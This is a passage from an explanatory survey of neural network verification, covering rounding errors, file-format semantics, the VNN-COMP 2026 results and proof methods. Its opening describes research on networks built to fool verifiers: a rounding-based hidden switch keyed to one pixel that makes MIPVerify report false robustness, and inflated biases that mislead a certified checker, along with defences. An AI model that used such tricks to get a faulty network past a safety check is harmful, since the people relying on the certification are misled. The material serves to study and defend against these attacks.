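In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues built networks whose behaviour changes completely with rounding. Their key neuron resembles the one with weights of 100,000,000, but its weights are about 10^17 because the network uses 64-bit arithmetic. The deployed program adds the bias last and gets 1. The solvers behind MIPVerify rounded the 1 away and treated the neuron as always off.

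The researchers used this neuron as a hidden switch in a digit recogniser. If the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network names the next digit, so it labels a 3 as a 4. MIPVerify checked whether changing each pixel by up to 0.1 could produce a wrong answer. It reported that this was possible for 4.38% of the test images, the same figure as for the network without the switch. The correct figure was 100%, since brightening that one pixel is enough.

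Zombori and colleagues also found that changing every weight at random by about one part in a billion defends against this attack. The two large products then no longer cancel exactly, which either disables the switch permanently or leaves it working in a way that the verifier can detect. The change did not affect the recogniser's accuracy. The researchers expect that other numerical attacks are possible.

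Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found false verdicts even from a robustness checker with a formal proof of correctness. That checker calculates in exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors, but its proof assumes that the network makes none either. On three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false verdicts only for distances of about 0.000002 or less. At the distances people usually test, a search found none for any test image.

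Murray then added 1,000,000 to the bias of every neuron in a digit recogniser's last hidden layer, and made the output layer subtract the effect. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers cause large rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The checker still classified 9,549 of 10,000 test images as robust, and at least 24 of those verdicts were false. After similar changes to a network for colour photographs, at least 370 robustness verdicts, or 7.9% of those issued, were false.

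So rounding is probably a minor risk for a network that its owner trained in good faith, but it is a serious one when somebody submits a network for approval and benefits if it passes.

### File formats without a semantics

Both attacks work even if the verifier's mathematics is correct, because the verifier and the deployed program interpret the same network differently. The usual file format does not specify which interpretation is right.

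That format is ONNX, which stores a network's operations, connections and weights. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) quotes ONNX's entire definition of convolution: "The convolution operator consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions. For other operations, the documentation refers readers to libraries such as PyTorch. ONNX also does not necessarily fix the order of arithmetic operations, so one file can give different outputs on different machines. A working group has been writing a precise semantics for part of ONNX since 2024, but in 2026 the semantics had no release date.

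The property to verify goes into a separate file, usually in a language called VNN-LIB. Version 1.0 borrowed its notation from SMT-LIB but never defined a grammar, so verifiers accepted incompatible variants. It also had no way to specify the type of number, and it didn't define what a query means, so nobody could prove that a verifier answers queries correctly.

Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, give the language a grammar, types and a formal semantics. Apart from a line for the version number, the claim about the distance network looks like this:

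```
(declare-network distance
    (declare-input  X float32 [2])
    (declare-output Y float32 [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.0))
```

As in Verus's queries, the assertions describe a counterexample, so "unsat" means that the claim is true. Version 2.0 also allows queries about several networks at once and about values inside a network.

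The meaning of Y depends on the ONNX file, which has no formal semantics. Roy and colleagues deal with this by listing what any network format would have to define, and they call such a set of definitions a network theory. It must provide:

- the types of number, such as float32, and the set of values that each type covers
- the form and type of tensors and networks, and the mathematical array that each tensor stands for
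- a way to refer to a network's outputs and to the values computed inside it
- a test for whether two networks have the same structure
- the exact mathematical function by which a network computes each output or inner value
- the meaning of comparisons and arithmetic on these numbers

Using these definitions, VNN-LIB 2.0 counts a query as satisfiable if some input makes every assertion true when the network theory's function supplies the outputs. Roy and colleagues formalised the standard in the Agda proof assistant. Supporting a new version of ONNX will require only a new network theory. But a network theory must specify the exact function that a network computes, and ONNX leaves that function undefined, so somebody still has to define it.

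A user can also write "real" in place of float32 in a query. The verifier may then treat the network as a function on real numbers, and the user acknowledges that the answer may be wrong for the program that runs. Many existing verifiers work this way, and Roy and colleagues did not want to exclude them.

### Judging a counterexample

Rounding also complicates VNN-COMP, the annual competition between network verifiers. If one tool reports a proof and another a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the counterexample to see which is right. In earlier years they accepted inputs and outputs that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that this tolerance changes the problem being solved. A property can be true within the stated limits and false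 just outside them, so two opposite answers could both count as correct.

In 2026 the input had to satisfy its limits exactly. The organisers ran each network with one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX files, on an ordinary processor. Suppose a counterexample to the distance claim must make y greater than 1:

| Output in the reference run | Verdict on the counterexample | Effect on a tool that reported a proof |
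|---|---|---|
| 1.00002 | Correct | Its answer counts as wrong |
| 0.99995 | Correct with tolerance, full points | None |
| 0.99 | Incorrect, with a penalty | None |

The middle row covers outputs that miss the limit by no more than 0.0001. The organisers do not penalise the tool in this case, because it may have found a true counterexample over the reals whose output ONNX Runtime rounds to the wrong side of 1. They also do not use the counterexample as evidence against other tools, so two contradictory answers can both earn points.

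No choice of tolerance would settle such cases, because the reference run is itself a rounded calculation. If the exact value of y is 1.00000001, one machine may print a number above 1 and another exactly 1, and ONNX does not specify which result is correct. If the competition always uses the same software, its verdict is repeatable, but another program running the same file might give a different one.

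### Verifying the C code

One way to remove the ambiguity is to translate the network into a C program and verify that program. C code specifies the number types and the order of operations, and the software verifiers from earlier sections already handle C.

Manino and colleagues used a benchmark of 912 C programs to test how well this works. The programs range from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 weights and biases. For functions of one number, the researchers found the right answer by trying every 32-bit input. They gave each of eight verifiers 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, a verifier gave the right answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong answer for 3%.

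| Kind of program | Number | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions, such as SoftSign | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| Mathematical functions, such as exp | 58 | 16% | 14% |
| Networks built for the benchmark | 380 | 6–10% | 0–4% |
| Networks trained for control tasks | 296 | 3% | 0% |
| Networks that estimate probabilities | 35 | 0% | 0% |

Most of the incorrect answers were false alarms, but one verifier, PeSCo, accepted ten faulty programs. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, along with 121 false alarms. ESBMC, which the researchers help develop, gave 162 correct answers and no incorrect ones. These were the 2024 versions. ESBMC's 2025 version solved 231 programs with ten errors, and its 2026 version solved 114 with none.

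Part of the difficulty is again missing semantics, because functions such as exp come from C's mathematical library, which each system may implement differently. When the researchers supplied the source code of one implementation, CBMC and Pinaka avoided nearly all their earlier errors on the programs that use the library, but several other verifiers solved fewer programs because they had more code to analyse.

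The translation itself rarely changed the answer. The last two groups in the table came from the network verifiers' own competition and contain 208 properties that those verifiers had refuted by a counterexample. For 206 of these properties, a counterexample also worked on the C code.

### Bounding the rounding error

A verifier can also reason about the real-valued network and then allow for the largest error that rounding could cause. A user might instead prove robustness for a distance of 0.1 and claim it only for 0.09999, but Jia and Rinard point out that nothing guarantees this informal margin is large enough.

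Murray calculates the margin. The original check uses a number L that limits how fast the winning score's lead can shrink as the input changes. If the lead is m and the permitted distance is ε, the answer is robust over the reals when m > L·ε. Murray adds a bound E on rounding, at the example itself and at every input within ε of it, and requires

```
m  >  L·ε + E
```

If the lead is 0.5, L = 1.2 and ε = 0.3, then L·ε = 0.36, so the check succeeds only if E is below 0.14. E is huge when the biases are huge. The new check rejected every false verdict that Murray had found.

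The table gives the share of test examples that pass the robustness check. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and used the measurements to tighten E.

| Data | Real numbers | With E | With E, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST, clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10, colour photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
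| HIGGS, particle physics | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 kinds of character | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 kinds of character | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The loss on photographs is large because they contain more numbers, which makes the inputs, and therefore the rounding errors, large compared with the permitted change. The size of the network is not the cause, since the network for 62 kinds of character has the same design. In 16-bit arithmetic, which many accelerators use for speed, the check can't prove anything.

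Checking one example takes milliseconds. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the tool is an unverified Python program of about 2,000 lines. The theory also assumes that the machine rounds the result of each operation in the standard way. TensorFlow, a common library, replaces 32-bit numbers very close to 0 with 0, so Murray ran the networks with other software and extended the theory to this case on paper but not in Rocq.

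The order of addition can also make a bound wrong. Slides from the car supplier Continental (2026) give an example in 64-bit arithmetic, the sum of 2^53, 1 and 1. A verifier that adds 1 + 1 first gets exactly 2^53 + 2, so even with careful rounding its interval contains only that number. A machine that starts with 2^53 rounds away both ones and returns 2^53, which is outside the interval. The slides describe two new verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, that account for different orders.

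None of these studies bounds the error from input to output for very large networks. *TAO* (2025), whose experiments include a language model with eight billion parameters, bounds the error of each operation separately and calls tracking error through a whole deep network impractical.

### Using integers

Integer addition gives the same result in every order, provided no sum is too large for its format. A quantised network uses integers or other coarsely spaced values instead of ordinary floating-point numbers. If a neuron multiplies 784 signed 8-bit inputs by 8-bit weights and adds the products, the sum is at most 784 × 128 × 128, about 12.8 million, which easily fits into 32 bits. The designers still have to specify how the program rounds the sum back to 8 bits for the next layer.

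Jia and Rinard describe a version that works on floating-point hardware. Suppose every input to a layer and every weight is a multiple of 1/16. Each product is then a multiple of 1/256, and so is their exact sum. If the hardware's error is always less than 1/512, rounding its result to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact sum. The verifier and the machine then compute the same function, whatever order the machine adds the products in. In binarised networks, an extreme form of quantisation, verification can be both sound and complete.

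Even with exact agreement, verification can take a lot of computation. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) explains that fixed-point numbers, whose binary point never moves, are easier to analyse bit by bit than floating-point numbers, which must be aligned before they are added. For floating-point formats with a fixed exponent width, the paper shows that the memory a verifier needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, though the time may still grow exponentially.

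Quantisation also changes the weights, so a proof about the original network does not apply to the integer version. Users can verify the integer version from scratch, or try to prove that the two networks give similar outputs. VNN-LIB 2.0 supports this comparison by letting a query declare two networks with the same structure and different weights.

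## Proving properties of trained networks

A claim about a network has the same form as one about a program: for every input that satisfies a precondition P, the output satisfies a postcondition Q. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) express Q as the condition that a number f is positive. For local robustness, f is the score of the right class minus the highest other score. The verifier has to show that f is positive for every input that satisfies P.

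Most verifiers do this for the network as a function on real numbers and accept the risk from rounding. A network with one input is enough to show how they work:

```
y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x)        for -1 <= x <= 1
```

This is the distance network from the previous section, with x in place of x1 − x2. The claim is again that y is at most 1.

### Two cases for every neuron

A ReLU neuron is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off, returning 0. Once a verifier has set every neuron to on or off, the network is one linear function, and a procedure for linear arithmetic can check the claim quickly. But each additional neuron doubles the number of combinations, so two neurons have four and 300 neurons have 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. Many combinations are impossible (in the example, both neurons can be on only if x is 0), but finding them also takes work.

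No known method avoids this growth on every network. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) credits the proof that the problem is NP-hard to Katz and colleagues in 2017. They used 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses with three parts each. To turn such a list into a network, let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. Each clause becomes one neuron:

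```
a or b or not c      becomes      ReLU(c - a - b)
```

The neuron returns 1 if a and b are 0 and c is 1, which is the only way to make the clause false. For every other choice of zeros and ones, it returns 0. The first output is 1 minus the sum of the clause neurons' outputs, so it equals 1 only if every clause is true.

An input of 0.5 would get round this, because it is neither true nor false. The second output therefore adds up, for every variable x,

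```
ReLU(x) - 2 * ReLU(x - 0.5)
```

which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The clauses have a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A verifier that always answered quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. In the other direction, a counterexample is easy to check once somebody has found it. Together these two facts make the search for a counterexample NP-complete.

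This applies to the worst case. Networks trained for practical use are often much easier to verify, and the methods below try to settle as many neurons as possible without trying both cases.

### Reluplex and integer programming

Katz and colleagues published the hardness proof together with Reluplex, an SMT solver for ReLU networks. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints that starts from some assignment of values and repairs one violated limit at a time. Reluplex also lets a neuron's output temporarily differ from the ReLU of its input, and repairs those mismatches too. It splits a neuron into its two cases only if that neuron keeps needing repairs, so it never has to consider most of the combinations of cases.

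The main test was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs and 300 neurons. According to Ladner and colleagues' report on VNN-COMP 2026, the original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question. One of them, PyRAT, took between one and three seconds on each of the first 45. Faster hardware explains part of the improvement, but better ways of bounding a network's values probably explain more.

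Mixed-integer programming gives the two cases to a general optimisation solver. A neuron with input z between −1 and 1 and output h gets an extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1:

```
h >= 0
h >= z
h <= a
h <= z + 1 - a
```

If a is 1, the second and fourth lines force h to equal z. If a is 0, the first and third force h to be 0. The solver then looks for the largest possible y. MIPVerify, the verifier described in the previous section that gave wrong answers because of rounding errors, works this way. The limits on z must be known in advance, and the closer they are to the true range, the less the solver has to search.

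### Bounds without cases

Bound propagation computes limits that a network's values cannot exceed, and tries to prove the claim from these limits alone. The simplest kind uses intervals. In the example, x and −x both lie between −1 and 1, so each neuron returns something between 0 and 1, and their sum is at most 2. This bound is true but too weak to prove the claim, because it allows both neurons to return 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

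Splitting the problem into the cases x ≥ 0 and x < 0, as in the previous section's proof, fixes this. In each case, one neuron is off and the other returns at most 1.

Linear relaxation reaches the same answer without splitting. It replaces each ReLU with two straight lines, one that is never below it and one that is never above it. For an input z between −1 and 1, the upper line goes from 0 at z = −1 to 1 at z = 1, so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2. (Adding the last two lines of the integer encoding gives the same limit.) For the two neurons:

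```
ReLU(x)   <=  ( x + 1) / 2
ReLU(-x)  <=  (-x + 1) / 2
y         <=  1
```

Adding the lines cancels the x. Intervals don't allow this cancellation because they record only each neuron's range, not how the neuron depends on x.

CROWN, published in 2018, applies this idea to deep networks. Like the weakest-precondition method for programs, it works backwards. It writes the output in terms of the last layer's neurons, replaces each neuron with its upper or lower line, and continues until only the network's inputs remain.

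The lower line can have any slope between 0 and 1, and the slope affects how tight the bound is. With slope s for the first neuron and t for the second, the example gives y ≥ s·x − t·x. If s is 1 and t is 0, this shows only that y is at least −1. If the slopes are equal, it shows that y is at least 0, which is the true minimum. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts all the slopes in a network step by step to improve the final bound. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a true bound, so a bad choice can only make the bound too loose to prove the property.

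Other tools, including PyRAT and CORA, use zonotopes, which describe a set of values by a centre and several error terms that vary independently between −1 and 1. Since x also varies between −1 and 1, it can serve as one of these terms. The expression x/2 + 1/4 is always within 1/4 of the first neuron's output, and −x/2 + 1/4 is always within 1/4 of the second's. Adding the two expressions cancels x again and leaves 1/2 with two errors of at most 1/4 each, so y lies between 0 and 1.

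### Branch and bound

Linear relaxation is not always enough. The binary check in the 3-SAT network shows why:

```
r = x - 2 * ReLU(x - 0.5)        for 0 <= x <= 1
```

At x = 0.5 the neuron returns 0, so r is 0.5. The relaxation also allows the value on the upper line, 0.25, which would make r equal 0. It therefore accepts a half-true variable. Splitting the neuron into its two linear cases prevents this, because r then equals x when x is below 0.5 and 1 − x otherwise, so r is 0 only when x is 0 or 1.

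Branch and bound makes such splits only where it needs them. Ren and colleagues describe the algorithm with a queue of problems that at first contains only the original one:

1. Take a problem from the queue and compute a lower bound on f, the number that has to be positive.
2. If the bound is positive, this problem is proved.
3. If not, choose a neuron, and put two new problems in the queue, one with that neuron on and one with it off.
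4. If every neuron already has a fixed case and the bound is still negative, the claim is false.
5. When the queue is empty, the original claim is proved.

For the weaker claim that y is below 1.5, f is 1.5 − y. If the tool uses only intervals, its first lower bound on f is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. After one split, the lower bound is 0.5 in both cases, and the queue is empty.

α,β-CROWN, the strongest tool in recent competitions, combines this search with α-CROWN's bounds. The β stands for extra multipliers that bring the split conditions, such as x ≥ 0, into the calculation. It runs on graphics processors, which can bound many cases at once, and falls back on integer programming for some small networks. For networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, tools can also cut the input range into smaller pieces instead of splitting neurons. NeuralSAT adds the clause learning that SMT solvers use, applied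 to combinations of neuron cases.

A long sequence of splits takes a long time because the tool computes new bounds after each one. Ren and colleagues noticed that f's lower bound almost always rises along such a sequence. Their tool therefore splits several neurons at once and goes back if it has split more than necessary. On 500 problems with digits and small colour photographs, this reduced the average time by 17% to 30%. The bound occasionally falls, since α,β-CROWN chooses new slopes after every split and may choose worse ones. In four of the five networks they studied, the bound never fell in at least 97% of the sequences.

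Reluplex, integer programming and branch and bound are complete for ReLU networks if their arithmetic is exact. Intervals, zonotopes and linear relaxation without splitting are incomplete. If one of these incomplete methods fails to prove a property, the property may be false, or the bounds may be too loose. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns of "stupid mistakes" from severe over-approximation, but also notes that such methods work well in practice. The result is also inconclusive when a complete tool reaches its time limit.

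SuperSimple, an entrant in the 2026 competition, shows roughly how much incomplete methods can prove. It first searches for a counterexample by repeatedly nudging the input in the direction that most reduces f. If that finds nothing, it tries CROWN and then α-CROWN, without splitting. It proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. On a set of malware classifiers, it proved 120 of the 121 properties that α,β-CROWN did, so splitting helped very little there.

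### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has compared network verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run all tools themselves on rented computers of equal cost. In 2026 the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, no answer earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 150. The best tool on each benchmark then received a score of 100 and the others a proportional score, so the maximum total was 2,400.

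| Tool | Score | Solved | Of these, proved | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 94 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 0 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 1 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 2,048 | 1,026 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 632 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 14 |
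| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 799 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 683 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 204 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 254 | 955 |

The last column counts both false proofs and invalid counterexamples. Invalid counterexamples are less dangerous because anyone can detect them by running the network. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out. Wrong answers are penalized so heavily that NeuralSAT scored zero on a benchmark of sentence classifiers, despite giving 963 right answers and only 86 wrong ones.

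α,β-CROWN had also won in 2025, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked NeuralSAT second. The runner-up in 2026 was new. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that they described what they wanted and the AI wrote the code. Most of its methods were already known, including zonotopes, integer programming and slopes chosen as in α-CROWN. Its developers think that its branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors may be new.

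The same two people, with a colleague, also entered nnenum, a tool that Bak had published years earlier. It came eleventh, although it ran without a graphics processor and on only about half as many benchmarks. Bak is one of the competition's organisers, but the scoring is automatic and the results are public. So an AI agent can now produce a network verifier nearly as good as the best ones that specialist teams have developed over many years. Nobody has proved Vibecheck's code correct, but the same is true of its main rivals, and of the top two tools, only Vibecheck gave no wrong answers.

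### Which networks the tools can handle

The table shows what α,β-CROWN achieved on some of the benchmarks.

| Network | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, binarised | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
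| Photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. α,β-CROWN proved every property of the largest network, but some of these properties let only a single pixel change, which leaves most neurons in a known state. The vision transformers were much harder to verify, even though they have about 2,000 times fewer parameters. The benchmarks are also not a random sample, because for both sets of photographs with 100 or 200 classes, the proposers removed the images whose properties plain CROWN could already prove.

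Local robustness can be difficult to prove even for networks trained to make such proofs easy. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six such image classifiers, using 10,000 test images for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 cases. For one wide network, it timed out on 14.3% of the images.

### Checking the verifiers' answers

The organisers usually don't know the right answer to an instance in advance, so a false proof earns the same 10 points as a true one unless a tool finds a valid counterexample.

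For example, ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 properties on the vision transformer benchmark, while the next best tool managed 123. The proofs may be valid, but the benchmark's proposers warn that it may fail to expose unsound tools, because they removed almost all images for which a search could find a counterexample. On another benchmark, ACT got seven of the eight false properties wrong. Its vision transformer result also lowered the other tools' scores, because each tool is scored relative to the best one. α,β-CROWN received 61.5 points instead of 100 on that benchmark, which accounts for most of the 56 points it lost in the whole track.

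Two benchmarks address this problem by using instances whose answers are already known. SAT ReLU uses the 3-SAT encoding described above. It contains 100 formulas with up to 100 variables each. Half of the formulas have a solution, and the author knew which ones before building the networks. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright got all 100 right, so the theoretical hardness causes little difficulty on problems of this size, which are small for a SAT solver. CORA gave one wrong answer and SuperSimple gave 14.

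SoundnessBench contains networks with counterexamples that its designers, the α,β-CROWN team, know but made hard to find with the usual search, which changes the input in small steps. A tool with a soundness bug may miss a counterexample and report a proof, which the designers can then refute with the counterexample.

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
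| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

α,β-CROWN's only wrong answer in the main track was thus on its own team's benchmark. CORA found none of the counterexamples but made no false claims either, which is how a sound tool should fail. For the future, Ladner and colleagues are considering using known answers to judge the tools directly.

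A tool can give few wrong answers and still be unsound. SobolBox evaluates the network at many well-spread points, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports a proof if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these proofs unsound, yet it gave only two wrong answers. Such a tool can look much like a verifier until someone submits a network with a violation where the search is unlikely to find it.

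### Certificates for networks

Known answers test a verifier on a few networks. A certificate lets a user check the verdict on the network that matters. For a proved property, it can list the cases that the verifier split and give multipliers for each, as in the certificates for linear arithmetic described earlier. In the example, suppose somebody claims that y can be greater than 1:

```
x >= 0:    y = x,     x <= 1,     y > 1      contradiction
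x <  0:    y = -x,    x >= -1,    y > 1      contradiction
```

The checker confirms that the two cases cover every x and adds up the facts in each. A real certificate can be very long, because a difficult property may need many thousands of cases.

Isac, Barrett, Zhang and Katz added certificates to Marabou, the successor of Reluplex, in 2022. In 2025 Elboher and colleagues extended the approach to verifiers that first replace the network with a simpler abstraction. The developers of NeuralSAT have also published a method for generating and checking proofs. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory certificates as a longer-term goal for the competition. The 2026 competition did not require them, so a user of the winning tool still has to trust its code and floating-point arithmetic. Even with a certificate, a proof that treats the network's arithmetic as exact would not cover rounding on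 the machine that runs the network.

### Memory and transformers

Verifiers can run out of memory as well as time. Linear relaxation bounds each neuron by a linear function of earlier neurons or the inputs, and stores a coefficient for each pairing. Between two layers of 10,000 neurons, the upper bounds alone need 100 million coefficients, or 400 megabytes at four bytes each. Branch and bound may need a separate set for each case it processes in parallel. The graphics processors in the competition had at most 24 gigabytes of memory.

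Standard implementations keep all these numbers on a single processor, according to Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026). In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, they adapt two techniques from the training of large models to spread the numbers over several processors. Duong et al., in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, instead divide the network into parts and verify one at a time. The values passing from one part to the next must satisfy a stated condition, which acts as a contract between procedures does. If the condition is too weak, the tool refines it. On seven networks and 140 properties, this method proved nearly seven times as many properties as the best existing verifiers.

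Attention makes transformers, the networks behind language models, harder to verify. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each by a list of numbers called an embedding. Attention then updates each token's embedding with a weighted average of information from the others. To compute the weights, the network multiplies numbers that both depend on the input, then applies exponentials and a division. None of these operations becomes linear when the verifier fixes a few on/off cases, so it has to enclose each one in approximate bounds, and the errors grow from layer to layer. The vision transformers in the competition had only two or three layers, and the proposers had replaced one of the usual operations with a simpler one to make verification easier.

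For language, the competition avoids the problem. In its benchmark of sentence classifiers, a pretrained language model turns each sentence into numbers, and the tools verify only the 4,000-parameter classifier that comes after it, so the proof does not cover the language model.

Some researchers have begun to apply these methods inside language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) starts from findings about how a model processes one input and tries to prove that they also hold for all nearby embeddings. It tests models ranging from a transformer with 1,218 parameters to GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million. For GPT-2, it certifies statements about attention in the first layers, but not about the text the model writes. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* uses CORA's zonotopes on language models, again with a sound but incomplete method. In September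 2026 the developers of NeuralSAT published ZonoGPT, whose title calls it a step "towards" a way of describing sets of values for verifying large GPT models.

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards. *StructZO* (2026), a paper on more efficient fine-tuning, includes experiments on an open model with 30 billion parameters, about 240 times as many as GPT-2 small. The leading companies seldom publish the sizes of their models, but some of those models are probably many times larger still.

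## What to require of behaviour learned from data

Even a much faster verifier needs a property to prove. Suppose a carmaker wants to show that a camera network recognises every pedestrian:

```
for every image x:
    if    x shows a pedestrian
    then  the score for "pedestrian" is the highest
```

Nobody has a formal definition of "shows a pedestrian", just as nobody has one for the images of a 3 in the opening section. It would have to include people at night or half hidden behind a van, and exclude people on posters. Anyone who had such a definition could run it in place of the network. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, observe that specifying the right inputs by hand is no easier than programming a solution to the task. Sorting is different, because people can define "in ascending order, with the same elements" without knowing how to sort.

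Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, find difficulties with all three of a verifier's inputs: the property, the environment and the system. They doubt that anyone can write the property for tasks that amount to imitating human judgement. The environment is hard to model because nobody can list everything in rush-hour traffic that might affect a car, whereas a device driver has a well-defined interface. If the model allows the traffic to do anything, the verifier reports so many impossible accidents that its results are useless. A system that keeps learning may also change after it is verified, so the verification may no longer apply.

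They also point out that formal methods usually check whether a property holds, while training minimises a numerical loss. A network that misses one pedestrian in a thousand may have a very low loss, but it violates a requirement to detect every pedestrian. They mainly advise specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from any object. They think an inexact specification could be enough for the network itself.

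### Rules from the domain

Specifications are easiest to write when the inputs have a physical meaning. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to avoid a collision, replace a lookup table of more than two gigabytes with less than three megabytes of weights. According to *Reluplex* (2017), the system takes seven inputs. Two of them, the previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values), determine which of the 45 networks to use, and the other five go into that network. The network scores "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

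Engineers who designed the system wrote properties for it. There are ten in the usual set, and this is the third:

```
if    1500 <= distance <= 1800                  (feet)
and   -0.06 <= direction of intruder <= 0.06    (radians, 0 = straight ahead)
and   heading of intruder >= 3.10               (radians, 3.14 = opposite to ours)
and   own speed >= 980                          (feet per second)
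and   speed of intruder >= 960
then  "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score
```

Reluplex proved this property for all 42 networks on which its developers tested it. It is narrow, though. Two aircraft this close, flying at each other at these speeds, would meet in less than a second. The property also rules out only one of the five answers, so a network that always advised "weak left" would satisfy it. Like a weak specification of code, it is useful but far from a full description of the task.

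The quality of such rules depends on the experts who write them. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) says it is unclear how good the expert-written specifications in the verifiers' competition are. It derives properties from reference algorithms, which are conventional programs that do the same task as the network.

### Local robustness

Nobody can write a comparable rule about the brightness of one pixel. But people can say that a tiny change to a picture should not change the answer. For an example x0, local robustness requires:

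```
for every x:  ||x - x0|| <= ε  implies  f(x) and f(x0) have the same top class
```

This formula for local robustness needs an example but no definition of a pedestrian. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) says research has concentrated on local robustness because it still makes sense for images and text, where a full specification is usually impractical.

Somebody has to choose the distance measure and the radius ε. The usual distance is the largest change to any single input number. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.1 lets all 784 pixels of a digit change by 0.1 at once. Moving a white stroke sideways by its own width leaves the digit the same but changes some pixels from 0 to 1, so the distance is 1. One alternative is to count the changed pixels, but in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr,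 Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels.

The task doesn't determine the radius around an input within which a network's output should stay the same. Reluplex's developers tried five arbitrary inputs on one ACAS Xu network. At one input, the network's advice was robust for a radius of 0.025 but not for 0.05, and at three others it was robust for 0.1. They concluded that users would have to set acceptable radii separately for different inputs.

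### Properties that compare several runs

Global robustness does not depend on an example. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, motivate it with adaptive cruise control, where similar traffic situations should not lead to drastically different commands:

```
for all x and x' in the allowed range:
    ||x - x'|| <= ε  implies  |f(x) - f(x')| <= δ
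```

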